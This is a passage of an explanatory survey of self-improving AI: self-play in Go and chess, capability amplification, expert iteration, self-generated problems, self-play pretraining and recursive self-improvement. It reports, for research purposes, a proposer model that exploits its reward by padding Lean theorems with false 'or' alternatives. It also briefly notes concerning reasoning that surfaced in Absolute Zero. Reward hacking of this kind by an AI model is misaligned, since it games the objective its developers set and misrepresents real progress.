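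Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on human games. That network was better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours. AlphaGo Zero found many standard corner sequences for itself and later came to prefer variations that professionals hadn't known. It didn't learn about "ladders", long capturing sequences that human beginners learn early, until late in its training.

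The developers still gave the program the legal moves, a simulator that applied the rules perfectly, a scoring method and the fact that rotating or reflecting a Go board does not change the game. They also designed the network. When they trained different designs on the same self-play games, a newer type of network added over 600 Elo points, and combining the two outputs in one network added about 600 more.

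### AlphaZero and what games provide

AlphaZero applied nearly the same method to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, with a separate network for each. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) left out the rotations and reflections because chess and shogi lack these symmetries. In 100-game matches, AlphaZero won 28 and drew 72 against the chess program Stockfish, and won 90 and lost eight against the shogi program Elmo. It also won 60 of 100 Go games against the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) credits it as the first program to be both general and strong.

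AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, because its network directed the search to promising moves. Silver, Hubert and colleagues suggest that this search also suits neural networks because it averages the network's estimates, so many of the errors cancel out. Traditional chess programs assume that each side will choose its best move, so one badly misjudged position can determine the result of the whole search.

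These programs are the clearest case of improvement without a more capable teacher. They began with random weights, so unlike a language model, they could not have learned a method from pre-training text. By the end, nobody could have taught AlphaGo Zero to play better Go. The blog post *truth from zero* (2017) puts its rating more than 1,500 points above the best human players. Google DeepMind (2017), which built the program, described it as its own teacher.

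The method relies on features of board games that few other activities share. A program can try any move and see exactly what follows, whereas a chemist has to run the experiment. The rules automatically determine the result of every game. The opponent is a copy of the learner and improves with it, so practice stays at a suitable level. The choices are also limited, and AlphaZero's network covers every possible chess move with 4,672 options. Programs can also play quickly enough to practise on an enormous scale. AlphaZero's chess training used 44 million games and took nine hours on thousands of specialised processors.

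Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues say their approach applies most directly to games in which one side's gain is the other's loss and both sides can see everything. Poker is different because the value of a bet depends on cards the player cannot see.

### Capability amplification

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described a version of the idea for questions with no rules to settle them. His essay *Capability amplification* (paulfchristiano, 2019) defines amplification as using a system A many times, with more computation, to build a better system A⁺. A might answer in one second, while A⁺ might take a day.

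His example is whether table salt or table sugar is more soluble in water. A can't answer this directly, but a person can ask A how to measure solubility, then how much salt (360 grams) and sugar (2 kilograms) dissolve in a litre of water. A⁺ can therefore answer that sugar is about six times more soluble. A developer could then train a fast system to do better than A, amplify that system and repeat the process.

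In this example, A already contains the two facts, and a person chooses the questions and combines the answers. Christiano wanted a way to define good behaviour for AI systems that go beyond imitating people, so he had reason to keep a person involved. Without the person, A would have to break up the question on its own.

Christiano asks which systems a given method of amplification can eventually reach, and uses the term "obstruction" for a barrier the method cannot cross. Suppose many copies of a person who has never seen calculus each work for one day, and together have to write a textbook on general relativity. One day may be too short for any copy to understand the subject, so the copies would have to write correct sentences about it with the understanding spread among them. Christiano thought this sounded hard, and expected amplification to be less tractable than the other research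 problems he had outlined.

In a comment on the essay, Rohin Shah pointed out that anyone who could efficiently amplify any weak system could start with a randomly initialized network and amplify it repeatedly until it solved the whole problem. AlphaGo Zero did almost exactly this in Go, where tree search improves even a poor player. Nobody has a similarly reliable way to improve an arbitrary answer to an arbitrary question.

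### From board games to worked answers and proofs

Thomas Anthony, Zheng Tian and David Barber independently developed a similar loop in 2017 for the board game Hex and called it expert iteration. A tree search is the expert, and a network is the apprentice that learns to imitate it. The term is now also used for language models, where the "expert" is often the same model given many attempts, with a way to discard the bad ones.

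STaR, which Eric Zelikman and colleagues introduced in 2022, is an early example. A language model writes out its reasoning for each question, and the developers train it only on reasoning that reaches the right answer. If the model gets a question wrong, they show it the right answer, ask for reasoning that leads there, and train it to produce that reasoning without the hint. STaR needs an answer key but no worked solutions. Like other training on outcomes, it can reward faulty reasoning.

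A formal proof checker removes that weakness. AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind announced in 2024, adapted AlphaZero's method to proofs in the formal language Lean. A network suggests steps, a search explores them and Lean checks the result. The network then trains on the successful proofs. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems after people had translated them into Lean. The system took up to three days, while contestants had nine hours.

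Like the rules of Go, Lean specifies exactly what each step does and reliably shows whether the attempt succeeded. But theorem proving has no opponent that gets stronger with the learner, so training also needs a supply of problems at the right level of difficulty.

### Longer and longer sums

When problems come in a natural order of difficulty, a learner may be able to train on its own answers without a checker. Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues tried this with small transformers of 14 million parameters in *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025). They first trained a model on two million additions with correct answers. In each later round, the model answered 50,000 new problems that were one digit longer, then trained on its own answers along with the earlier data. The method works only if a model trained on sums of up to n digits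 can already do most sums with n + 1.

The headline result is an extension from 10-digit to 100-digit addition, but the main experiments covered different ranges depending on digit order. With the units digit first, a model trained on correct answers of up to 16 digits became nearly perfect at 100 digits without any filtering of its own answers. In the normal order, a model that started with up to 10 digits needed filtering to stay above 98 percent accuracy up to about 70 digits, and its performance collapsed within ten rounds without it.

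Normal order is harder because the model must write the leading digit first, and that digit can depend on all the others. For example, 4,999 + 5,000 is 9,999, but 4,999 + 5,001 is 10,000. When the model writes the units digit first, it needs only two digits and a carry at each step.

Wrong answers were often too short, so within each batch of similar problems the filter discarded any answer that was shorter than the longest by more than a set amount. This requires no answer key, but someone has to notice that longer sums should have longer answers.

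Multiplication needed a stronger filter, so Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues trained five models from different random starting points and kept an answer only if at least four agreed. On products of a 5-digit and a 6-digit number, the models were right an average of 31 percent of the time, but the answers that passed the vote were 93.3 percent correct. With both the vote and the length filter, the models went from 5-digit multiplication to nearly perfect 9-digit multiplication in 31 rounds. Without filtering, accuracy on 6-digit multiplication was only 13.7 percent after seven rounds. Separately trained models are less likely to make the same mistake than one model answering several times, so their agreement is a better filter.

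Filtering matters because errors build up. If each round preserved only 99 percent of the previous round's accuracy, about 40 percent would remain after 90 rounds. In practice the decline can speed up, since a model trained on worse answers produces still worse ones for the next round. Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues call this an error avalanche. They also added errors deliberately and found that the models tolerated them up to a threshold, which was higher in later rounds. Realistic errors, such as a missing digit, did more damage than random answers. The models did not correct their old mistakes either, and their accuracy on problems with wrong training answers fell over further rounds.

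The models learned a method rather than memorising answers, and it worked on numbers several times longer than any for which they had seen a correct answer. No teacher demonstrated the longer sums. But people supplied the problems in order of difficulty, and for multiplication they also chose a format with intermediate steps. For most real tasks, it is much less clear what counts as one step harder.

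### Searching without training

To examine how much of the improvement in answers requires training, *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) compared reinforcement learning with a slower way of sampling from the base model without further training. The method raises the probability of every complete response to a power α, usually 4, and rescales the results, so that probable responses become much more likely. It does not use known correct answers and leaves the model's weights unchanged.

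This differs from sampling at a low temperature, which sharpens one token at a time. In the earlier example, the model starts with "A" 60 percent of the time, although its most likely response starts with "B". At a temperature of ¼, it starts with "B" only about 16 percent of the time. Raising the probabilities of whole responses to the fourth power makes it start with "B" about 78 percent of the time.

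A computer cannot list every possible response, so Karan and Du approximate the result by repeated revision, using a standard technique called the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm. The model writes part of a response x, picks a random point in it and rewrites everything from there to get x′. It accepts the new version with probability

min(1, [p(x′)^α q(x | x′)] / [p(x)^α q(x′ | x)]),

where p is the base model's probability for a response and q(x′ | x) is the chance of proposing x′ as a revision of x. It makes about ten such attempts before extending the response by another 192 tokens. A follow-up with the same main title, *Reasoning with Sampling* (2026), cuts where the model was most uncertain about the next token, since those are probably the points where the reasoning could have gone another way.

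Karan and Du tested the method against GRPO trained on mathematics problems. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the scores in percent were:

| Method | MATH500 (mathematics) | HumanEval (programming) | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
| Power sampling | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
| GRPO | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |

On mathematics, power sampling achieved 87 percent of GRPO's gain over the base model. Lowering the temperature alone achieved 67 percent, so the more elaborate search added only 20 percentage points. Power sampling also kept its answers varied. On MATH500, it solved more problems than GRPO when both had several attempts at each problem, and with many attempts it matched the base model.

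The mathematics result is weakened because this Qwen model had apparently memorised many of the MATH-500 problems, so a search for probable responses may partly be retrieving their solutions. The programming and science scores are less open to this objection. Results for Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini add little to the comparison with training, since GRPO barely improved that model on mathematics and made it worse at programming.

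These findings support the view that ordinary reinforcement learning mostly makes good responses more likely, but training is still useful. Karan and Du estimate that power sampling generates nearly nine times as many tokens as a normal answer, and it repeats this extra computation for every question. Training does much of the computation once. The trained network can also become the starting point for a further search, whereas power sampling on its own always searches with the same base model.

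### A model that reorganises its own work

In *Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision* (October 2026), Lee, Xu and colleagues applied the loop to open-ended research tasks. Their model, Qwen3.6-27B, searched over workflows, which are written plans that divide a task among several copies of the model and specify what each copy does, what it reports back and in what order the copies work.

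For each practice task, the model proposed a workflow, carried it out, compared the result with its best so far and suggested a revision. It then ran the best workflow 18 times and ranked the results itself. Training used the records of the top 15 runs but omitted the workflow from the instructions, so the model had to learn to organise the work without being told how. The improved model then repeated the process.

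After two cycles, the model's score per output token was 1.2 to 1.6 times the base model's on four public research benchmarks, the first four in this table:

| Benchmark | Base model | After two cycles |
|---|---|---|
| ScienceAgentBench (percent solved) | 28.8 | 31.7 |
| MLR-Bench (score out of 10) | 1.58 | 2.40 |
| AstaBench (share of checklist met) | 0.053 | 0.067 |
| DSBench (1 = best human result) | 0.473 | 0.482 |
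| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (percent solved) | 37.5 | 35.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified (percent solved) | 62.6 | 61.1 |

The raw scores are less impressive than the ratios. The DSBench score rose by only 2 percent, so most of the improvement in score per token must come from shorter output. On MLR-Bench, where a missing paper scores zero, the model submitted 50 of 60 papers instead of 31, but the average score of submitted papers fell slightly, from 3.07 to 2.88. AstaBench shows the same pattern. The model got better at finishing its work, but there is no sign that the finished work was better. Scores on the last two benchmarks, which test programming, fell slightly.

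The evidence is stronger on three private tasks that Lee, Xu and colleagues kept out of training. Two outside judges, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, preferred the trained model's work to the base model's in 53.9 percent of comparisons after one cycle and 69.9 percent after two. Across all the private tasks, the model handed work to another copy of itself in 87 of 110 runs, up from 1 in 110 before training. However, when both models were given a general instruction to organise a team, the first-cycle model's win rate across all the private tasks fell from 62.4 to 53.5 percent. Much of the first cycle's gain therefore seems to come from using teamwork without being told to, which the base model could already do when asked.

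As in Go, the slow process still produced much better results than the fast one. The first-cycle model, working without a workflow, won only 17.3 percent of comparisons with the selected results of the workflows it had learned from. This gap leaves the model much to learn, provided it can still tell good results from bad. Its agreement with the outside judges rose from 73 to 93 percent over the two cycles, although training had included no examples of judging.

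GPT-5.5 wrote the practice tasks, but it did not solve them for the model or grade the work used in training. In a separate test, Lee, Xu and colleagues let GPT-5.5 propose and judge the workflows while the base Qwen model carried them out. This found successful workflows much sooner than Qwen did alone. Qwen still eventually found them for 11 of the 12 tasks, so the more capable model saved time on those tasks but wasn't essential.

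## Problems and data the system makes for itself

Search needs problems to work on. A Go program gets new positions by playing, but someone has to write problems for a reasoning model. In most experiments so far, people or a larger model wrote them. A model that wrote its own problems would not run out of them, and it could make them harder as it improved.

The usual method has two roles, which one model or two copies of it can fill:

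1. A proposer writes a batch of problems.
2. A solver attempts each problem several times.
3. A check determines which attempts are right.
4. Training rewards the solver for right answers, and the proposer for problems that the solver gets right only some of the time.
5. The updated models start again.

The proposer's reward depends on whether the solver can learn from the problem. Methods such as GRPO get no training signal from a problem when every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails. The two best-known systems account for this with different formulas. If s is the share of attempts that succeed, Absolute Zero gives the proposer a reward of 1 − s, or 0 when s is 0 or 1. R-Zero gives a reward of 1 − 2|s − ½|.

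| Successes in eight attempts | Absolute Zero's reward | R-Zero's reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.875 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 7 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 |

Absolute Zero favours problems that the solver can barely solve, while R-Zero favours those it solves half the time. A more important difference is how they determine which answers are right.

### Answers from running code

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, had a single model write and solve problems about short Python programs. Each problem involves a program, an input and the output that the program produces from it. The solver has to supply whichever part is missing:

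- **The output:** It works out what the program does to the input.
- **The input:** It finds an input that leads to the given output.
- **The program:** It sees some inputs and outputs with a short description, and writes a program that must also work on hidden examples.

Suppose the proposer writes a program that reverses a list and drops the first item, and chooses the input [3, 1, 4]. Python runs the program and gets [1, 3]. If the solver has to find the input, [3, 1, 4] and [3, 1, 9] are both correct answers, because the program returns [1, 3] for either.

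Because Python computes the answers, the proposer can pose a problem that it cannot yet solve and still get a reliable verdict. Zhao and colleagues supplied only one example, a program that returns its input unchanged. They discarded programs that crashed, gave different results when run twice or used potentially harmful packages.

They tried this on several pre-trained models and tested them on standard programming and mathematics problems. The scores are averages in percent:

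| Starting model | Programming, before and after | Mathematics, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.0 → 55.2 | 27.5 → 38.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 51.2 → 54.9 | 18.8 → 26.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 56.6 → 61.6 | 23.9 → 39.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 60.0 → 63.6 | 20.2 → 43.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.5 → 31.6 | 3.4 → 6.8 |

The mathematics gains are striking because the models practised only on programs. Averaged over mathematics and programming, the 7-billion-parameter Coder model beat the best comparable model by 1.8 points, although that model had trained on 57,000 curated problems. The Coder model compared less favourably in mathematics alone, where the other model scored 41.6.

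It is also unclear how much of the improvement was new ability. The version of Qwen2.5-7B that Qwen's own developers trained to follow instructions scored 37.0 in mathematics. Self-play brought the base model only slightly above that, so much of its gain may have come from abilities that many kinds of training would bring out. Llama gained less from self-play than Qwen models of similar size did, and less than it gained from ordinary reinforcement learning on problems that people had collected. It also occasionally wrote reasoning that concerned Zhao and colleagues, who called this an "uh-oh moment". After about 200 training steps, the smallest model seemed to stop improving on tests that resembled its practice problems, while the larger Qwen models kept improving.

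### Answers from a majority vote

Most questions don't come with a program that computes the answer. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) starts two models from the same base model, a Challenger that generates questions and a Solver that answers them. The Solver is trained with an agreement reward, which treats its most common answer to each question as correct. The success rate s is then the share of its answers that match that answer.

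With this method, Qwen3-4B-Base gained 6.49 points on mathematics tests and 7.54 on general reasoning tests. Huang, Yu and colleagues also report that, after three rounds, general reasoning scores rose by 3.81 points for Qwen3-8B-Base and 3.65 for OctoThinker-3B. No person or outside program checked answers during training.

The weakness comes from combining the vote with the Challenger's reward. Suppose four of the Solver's eight answers are 12 and the other four are all different. 12 wins the vote and is treated as correct, and the Challenger gets the highest possible reward. But the answers may disagree because the question is hard, because it is ambiguous or because it leaves out a necessary fact. The reward is the same in all three cases, so it encourages the Challenger to write questions on which the vote is least reliable. Answers computed by Python, by contrast, stay correct however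 hard the problem is.

Errors in such labels can build up when a model keeps training on them. In *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) repeatedly trained two Qwen mathematics models on answers the models had selected themselves. The smaller model's average score rose from 37.1 to 40.3 in three rounds, and the larger one's from 45.3 to 50.6. Further rounds brought little improvement or made the models worse, which Yu and colleagues attribute to accumulated errors in the labels.

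### Rounds with nothing new to learn

In *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran R-Zero for 15 rounds on Qwen3-4B-Base. Accuracy on separate problems peaked in round 4, levelled off and began to decline in round 9. Common warning signs, such as less variety in the model's wording or rewards, fluctuated without indicating when this would happen.

They suspected that the later rounds contained nothing the model had not already learned. To test this, they trained a small language model on the questions and answers from each round and measured how well it predicted those from the next. The cost of a text is the small model's cross-entropy loss, averaged over its tokens. What they call the learnable information gain of round t is

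Cₜ = average cost of round t − average cost of round t − 1,

with both costs measured by the model trained on round t − 1. If that model fits the earlier round exactly, the gain equals

KL(Pₜ ‖ Pₜ₋₁) + H(Pₜ) − H(Pₜ₋₁),

where Pₜ is the distribution of texts in round t, H is its entropy and KL measures how far the two distributions differ.

For example, suppose half the questions in one round are about algebra and half about geometry. Counting only the topic, each question has a surprisal of ln 2, or about 0.69. If the next round contains only algebra, the distribution changes but includes no new topic. Each question still has a surprisal of 0.69 under the first round's distribution, so the gain is zero.

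In the R-Zero run, the gain reached zero in round 3, one round before accuracy peaked and six rounds before it began to fall. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern with five other methods. They propose giving more weight to unfamiliar examples and stopping when the gain stays below a tenth of its first value for two rounds in a row.

Despite its name, the measure detects unfamiliar text, whether or not that text is useful. A round of random characters would have a very high gain because the small model could not predict them. A gain near zero is therefore a better reason to stop than a high gain is to continue. Stopping only preserves what the model has learned so far, and the loop still needs better problems for the model to improve further.

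### Proposers that exploit their reward

A reliable checker doesn't guarantee good problems either. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) studied this with formal proofs, which the Lean proof checker can verify. The researchers wanted the 7-billion-parameter model DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B to prove as many theorems as possible from a fixed set of 3,323. For each theorem the solver had not yet proved, a proposer wrote a simpler, related one for practice.

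When the proposer's reward depended only on how often the solver succeeded, more than 80 percent of its theorems eventually had conclusions of the form "A or B", compared with fewer than 10 percent of the original theorems. The conclusions also became nearly ten times as long as the originals. A proof of "A or B or C" needs to establish only one of them, but the solver must work out which one. The proposer can therefore make a theorem harder by adding false alternatives, without adding useful mathematics.

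Bailey and colleagues added a third role, the Guide, which is another copy of the starting model. It scores each practice theorem for how closely it relates to the unproved one and how clearly it is stated. The proposer's reward is this score multiplied by a reward for difficulty, so a theorem must score well on both. With the Guide, the practice theorems stayed about as long as the originals, and the share with "or" in their conclusions stayed about the same.

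The Guide's effect on the number of proofs was modest. Bailey and colleagues fitted a curve to each run and estimated that the solver would eventually prove 67.1 percent of the theorems with the Guide and 65.5 percent without it. Leaving out random halves of the data moved the estimate by about 1.1 points, so the 1.6-point gap is only a little larger than the uncertainty. Still, the run with the Guide was ahead throughout training.

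In one variant, the proposer didn't see the unproved theorems. It still wrote plenty of hard but solvable ones, but the solver did no better than with ordinary reinforcement learning. In another variant, the proposer wasn't trained. The solver did better than in the first, but it soon mastered the kinds of theorem the proposer wrote and ran short of practice.

Training the solver can also leave the proposer with little reward. Under one standard algorithm, the solver's eight attempts at each theorem quickly became repetitive and tended to all succeed or all fail. The proposer then received almost no reward and did not learn, so self-play gave essentially no improvement over ordinary training.

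After 6.3 million attempts, the full system had proved more of the theorems than the 671-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 did in four attempts at each. The comparison is very uneven, because the small model made about 1,900 attempts per theorem on the list, counting those on practice theorems, and trained on the list as it went. The result is still useful evidence that practice and computation can replace a much larger model when success can be checked automatically.

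The system also had outside help. GPT-5 mini removed theorems that seemed impossible to prove because of mistakes in translating them into Lean. GPT-4.1 mini wrote 2,048 examples to teach the Guide the format for its scores. Bailey and colleagues read the practice theorems, identified their flaws and instructed the Guide to give lower scores to theorems with those flaws, so people supplied much of the judgement about what makes a good problem.

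### Practice environments and outside documents

In *SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a proposer model writes whole environments for a solver instead of single questions. An environment is a program that responds to each of the solver's actions, such as a guessing game that reports how close each guess was. The proposer also writes a hint, and the solver plays both with and without it. The proposer's reward includes the difference between the solver's two average scores. In one puzzle about audio settings, the solver averaged 0.30 without the hint and 0.65 with it.

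A large difference suggests that the task is possible but the solver is missing an idea. It could also come from a task with nothing to learn, such as guessing an arbitrary password, if the hint gave the password away. The instructions forbid hints that reveal the exact answer. The remaining 60 percent of the reward depends on whether the solver wins about half the time.

The proposer also sees documents from a collection of 15,000 mathematics and science texts, and a memory of earlier environments that the solver found hard. Liu and colleagues removed these parts in turn, using a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters and eight tests of mathematics, science, programming and puzzles:

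| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 50.2 |
| Full SPADE | 58.3 |
| Without the documents | 53.5 |
| Without the memory | 53.2 |
| Without the memory or any training of the proposer | 40.5 |
| On a fixed set of environments written by GPT-5.5 | 53.0 |

They used these same tests to choose the best point in each run, so the figures are somewhat inflated. Most of the improvement was in puzzles. The score on one set of mathematical puzzles rose from 45.0 to 63.3, while accuracy on the 2025 AIME rose only from 61.5 to 62.8.

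The last two rows bear on whether a more capable teacher is needed. Environments written by GPT-5.5, the stronger model, stayed the same while the solver improved, and they helped much less than those the Qwen model wrote and adapted for itself. Writing its own environments did not always help the Qwen model, however. When the proposer had neither training nor a memory, the model ended up 9.7 points worse than when it started.

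The documents helped mainly by adding variety. By one measure, every 100 environments included the equivalent of 68 different ones when the system used documents, but only four when it didn't. The version without documents once produced the same rotating maze 41 times in a row. Liu and colleagues argue that a model given only its own output has no source of new ideas outside its weights, so it drifts towards what it already tends to produce.

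Yu and colleagues found a similar effect when they asked several models for 1,000 questions each. When the models had no examples to work from, the most varied set contained the equivalent of 12 distinct kinds of question. Prompting from a whole collection of existing instructions raised this to 29.1.

Other loops of this kind also work better with outside material, even when nobody supplies solutions. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) keeps R-Zero's loop but gives the proposer a few human-written examples. *GASP*, which trains programming models, directs the proposer towards real questions that the solver finds very hard, because a problem can be difficult without being informative.

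### Starting from random networks

All these systems begin with a pre-trained model, so the proposer has already trained on many problems written by people. AlphaZero began with random weights, but it had the rules of a particular game. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) investigates whether two random networks can teach each other something useful about text, images and sound without training on any of them.

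One network, the generator, writes computer programs. The other, the learner, is given the programs' output and learns to predict each byte, a number from 0 to 255, from the bytes before it. The programs use a tiny language whose eight basic instructions move along a row of memory cells, change the number in a cell, repeat a section, and read or print a number. Ten more symbols are shortcuts for common combinations. The language can express any computation, given enough time and memory. Every string of its symbols runs without an error, so even a random generator can produce data from the start.

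One program the generator found is +[.++]. The first + raises a cell from 0 to 1. The brackets repeat their contents until the cell contains 0. Each time, the dot prints the cell's value and ++ adds 2, so the output is 1, 3, 5, 7 and so on. After 255 the cell returns to 1, so it never reaches 0 and the program runs until it hits a limit on its length or running time.

Each round has four steps:

1. The generator writes new programs. The system adds slightly altered versions of earlier programs that earned high rewards, and repeats some old ones.
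2. A computer runs them all, supplying random numbers to any program that asks for input.
3. The learner takes one training step on the output.
4. The generator takes a step towards programs that earned a higher reward.

### A reward for building on recent learning

The reward is the hardest part to design, because there are no right answers and no solver that succeeds or fails. Rewarding output that the learner predicts badly would favour programs that print random numbers, which stay unpredictable forever. Cowsik and colleagues instead reward output that would change the learner in the same direction as its recent training has. In round e, the reward for output y is

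r = |⟨∇L(y), P ⊙ (θ_past − θ_now)⟩|.

Here ∇L(y) is the gradient of the learner's error on y, and θ_now and θ_past are the learner's weights now and in round e/2. P adjusts for the step size the training algorithm currently uses for each weight. The angle brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding the results.

Suppose the learner has only two weights, which have moved from (0, 0) to (3, 1), and ignore P. Then θ_past − θ_now is (−3, −1).

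| Output | Gradient | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Continues a pattern the learner is picking up | (−2, 0) | 6 |
| Would change the learner in an unrelated direction | (1, −3) | 0 |
| Already predicted perfectly | (0, 0) | 0 |

Training moves weights against the gradient, so the first output would raise the first weight further. Random numbers should get little reward because they push the weights in different directions each time, so the changes don't add up to a lasting one. Because of the absolute value, an output that would reverse recent learning can also get a high reward.

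Cowsik and colleagues chose this formula after trying several on small models. The table shows how well learners with a million parameters predicted three kinds of natural data after training with different rewards. The scores are in bits per byte, so lower is better, and guessing uniformly would cost 8:

| Reward for the generator | Web text | Photographs | Melodies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with learning since round e/2 | 5.34 | 5.96 | 2.20 |
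| The same rewards, shuffled among the programs | 5.96 | 7.14 | 3.26 |
| Agreement with the latest training step only | 6.39 | 7.22 | 3.35 |
| Actual fall in the learner's error | 7.40 | 7.59 | 4.14 |
| None, with programs written at random | 7.75 | 7.83 | 7.09 |

The chosen reward did best on all three. Shuffled rewards carry no information about which programs were useful, but they still led to far better results than random programs, and to most of the improvement on text and melodies. Other parts of the procedure, perhaps the way it alters and repeats programs, therefore seem to contribute a great deal.

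### Predicting data it never trained on

Cowsik and colleagues then trained models of several sizes for up to 34 billion tokens and tested them on text, photographs, speech, melodies, DNA, computer code and formal mathematics. For each kind of data, the error fell with the amount of computation C roughly as

L(C) = E + A C^(−α),

where E is the level that the error approaches, and A and α describe how far and how fast it falls. If α is 0.123, as it was for web text, ten times as much computation removes about 25 percent of the remaining distance to E. The same calculation gives these figures for other data, alongside figures from earlier studies that trained on the type of data in question:

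| Data | Reduction with self-play | Reduction with training on such data |
|---|---|---|
| Web text | 25% | 10–20% |
| Photographs | 14% or 28%, depending on how the bytes are arranged | 14–21% |
| Speech | 45% | 24–28% |
| C programs | 23% | 32% |
| Formal mathematics | 26% | 32% |

These percentages measure the rate of improvement, not how good the predictions are. Self-play can approach its limit quickly and still predict badly if E is high, and Cowsik and colleagues expect E to be higher without natural data. The smallest learner's 5.34 bits per byte on web text is still about two-thirds of the 8 bits per byte that uniform guessing would give.

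Learners trained on random programs from the same language improved much more slowly. The trained generator found programs that print Fibonacci numbers and cubic sequences within 512 rounds, while a search through 164 million random programs found neither. A language that can express every pattern is therefore not enough in practice, because nearly all its programs are useless. Later versions of the generator also produced data with higher epiplexity, and new learners trained on that data predicted natural text, images and audio better.

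For comparison, Cowsik and colleagues also trained learners on strings from randomly generated grammars, which have nested structure somewhat like that of sentences. These learners did better than the self-play learners on text and code but worse on images, music and speech. A person who knows what kind of data a model will face can still design better training data for it than self-play produces.

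The learner also gained some ability to learn in context. After enough examples in its input, it could reverse strings, look up pairs in a list and keep track of items added to and removed from a stack with nearly perfect accuracy. It also improved at finding the larger or smaller of several numbers and at adding two numbers. When adding, it began by guessing common values, then tried copying earlier numbers. After about four examples it got the lower half of each sum's binary digits right, and after eight it got the upper half right too. Learners trained on random programs showed little of this ability, and those trained on grammars were good mainly at looking up pairs.

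Here the learner got better at predicting familiar data and also learned a procedure for using new examples, without a teacher demonstrating the tasks. The tasks are very simple, though, and much closer to what short programs do than to mathematical reasoning.

These experiments used networks with fewer than 25 million parameters. Most of the language models in the studies above are hundreds of times larger, and nobody yet knows whether the trend continues at that size. People designed the networks, the programming language, the reward and the training algorithm. Natural data also had a small influence, because Cowsik and colleagues chose settings such as the step size by testing models on web text and DNA, although they never trained the models directly on either.

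### Universal structure and facts about a particular world

How can a model get better at predicting photographs without training on one? Cowsik and colleagues suggest that data contain two kinds of information. Universal structure consists of patterns that occur in many kinds of data, such as repetition, nesting and gradual change. Contingent information is specific to the world that produced the data, such as the spelling of English words or the capital of France. They express this by splitting the usual formula for a model's error:

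L = E + A/N^α + B/D_c^β + C/D_u^γ.

N is the number of parameters, D_c is the amount of contingent information and D_u is the amount of universal structure. The other letters are constants. Self-play can increase D_u but not D_c, so the third term stays fixed while the fourth shrinks. If D_u grows as a power of training time, the error falls as a power of training time, as it did in the experiments.

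The DNA test shows how much universal structure can help. The file uses eight symbols, because each of the four bases appears as a capital or a small letter. A model that has learned only which eight symbols appear needs 3 bits per byte. Capitals and small letters come in long runs, and a model that uses this pattern can save almost another bit. The smallest self-play learner scored 2.29 bits per byte, so it may have learned both patterns without learning anything about biology.

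Ordinary training increases both kinds of information at once, and the slower of the two improvements eventually determines how fast the error falls. Since self-play improved at similar rates without any new contingent information, Cowsik and colleagues suggest that universal structure may account for an important part of what models gain from more natural data. They inferred this rather than measuring it directly, and similar rates don't prove a common cause, because many processes follow power laws. The formula also can't be exact, since it makes the error infinite when D_c is zero.

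A further experiment supports the idea that the two kinds of information complement each other. Cowsik and colleagues continued training a learner with 24.4 million parameters on natural data after self-play. It needed 320 million tokens of environmental sounds to finish learning, while a network that started from random weights needed 496 million. For images, the figures were 421 million and 588 million. These totals leave out the computation for self-play, which a developer would have to run once. The difference in error between the two networks had narrowed considerably by the end of training, so self-play mainly helped the model learn faster from natural data.

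## Changing the learning procedure itself

A proposer that learns to write better problems changes how the solver learns, because it determines what the solver practises on. People still write the rule that turns this practice into new weights, and they choose the proposer's reward. If a system could improve those parts as well, each improvement might make the next one easier, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement.

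### Two updates and a test

In *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, Han, Luo and colleagues (2026) separate changes to the learner from changes to its learning procedure:

xₜ₊₁ = U(xₜ, Dₜ, φₜ),

φₜ₊₁ = R(φₜ, xₜ, Dₜ).

Here x is the learner, including its weights and any stored notes, and Dₜ is its experience in round t. The learning procedure φ determines how the system selects experience, turns it into feedback and computes an update. U applies φ to the learner, and R revises φ. In ordinary training φ never changes. Samuel revised φ by hand when he changed how his checkers program assigned credit to earlier moves.

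A system revises its own learning procedure if it produces the change itself, keeps it and uses it in later rounds. The change may still not help. Suppose a learner's accuracy rises from 40 to 50 percent in one round, the learner revises its procedure, and its accuracy then rises from 50 to 56 percent. The second gain is smaller, but progress may be harder from 50 percent. To find out whether the revision helped, we would also run the original procedure from 50 percent with the same budget and test both resulting systems on new problems. If the original procedure reaches only 53 percent, the revision added three points. If it reaches 58 percent, the revision lowered accuracy by two points, even though accuracy rose after the revision.

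Han and colleagues reserve their highest level of evidence for revisions that pass this test. They rank a score that keeps rising two levels lower, because a fixed learning procedure can also produce continued gains.

### EURISKO and its heuristics

Douglas Lenat, an AI researcher, built EURISKO around 1980 because his earlier program, AM, had stalled. AM used a fixed set of heuristics, or rules of thumb, to explore elementary mathematics. It started with sets and reached numbers and primes, but then found little else of interest. Lenat thought its heuristics no longer suited the concepts it had reached. EURISKO stored heuristics in the same form as its other concepts, so a heuristic for narrowing rules that rarely succeed could modify other heuristics or itself.

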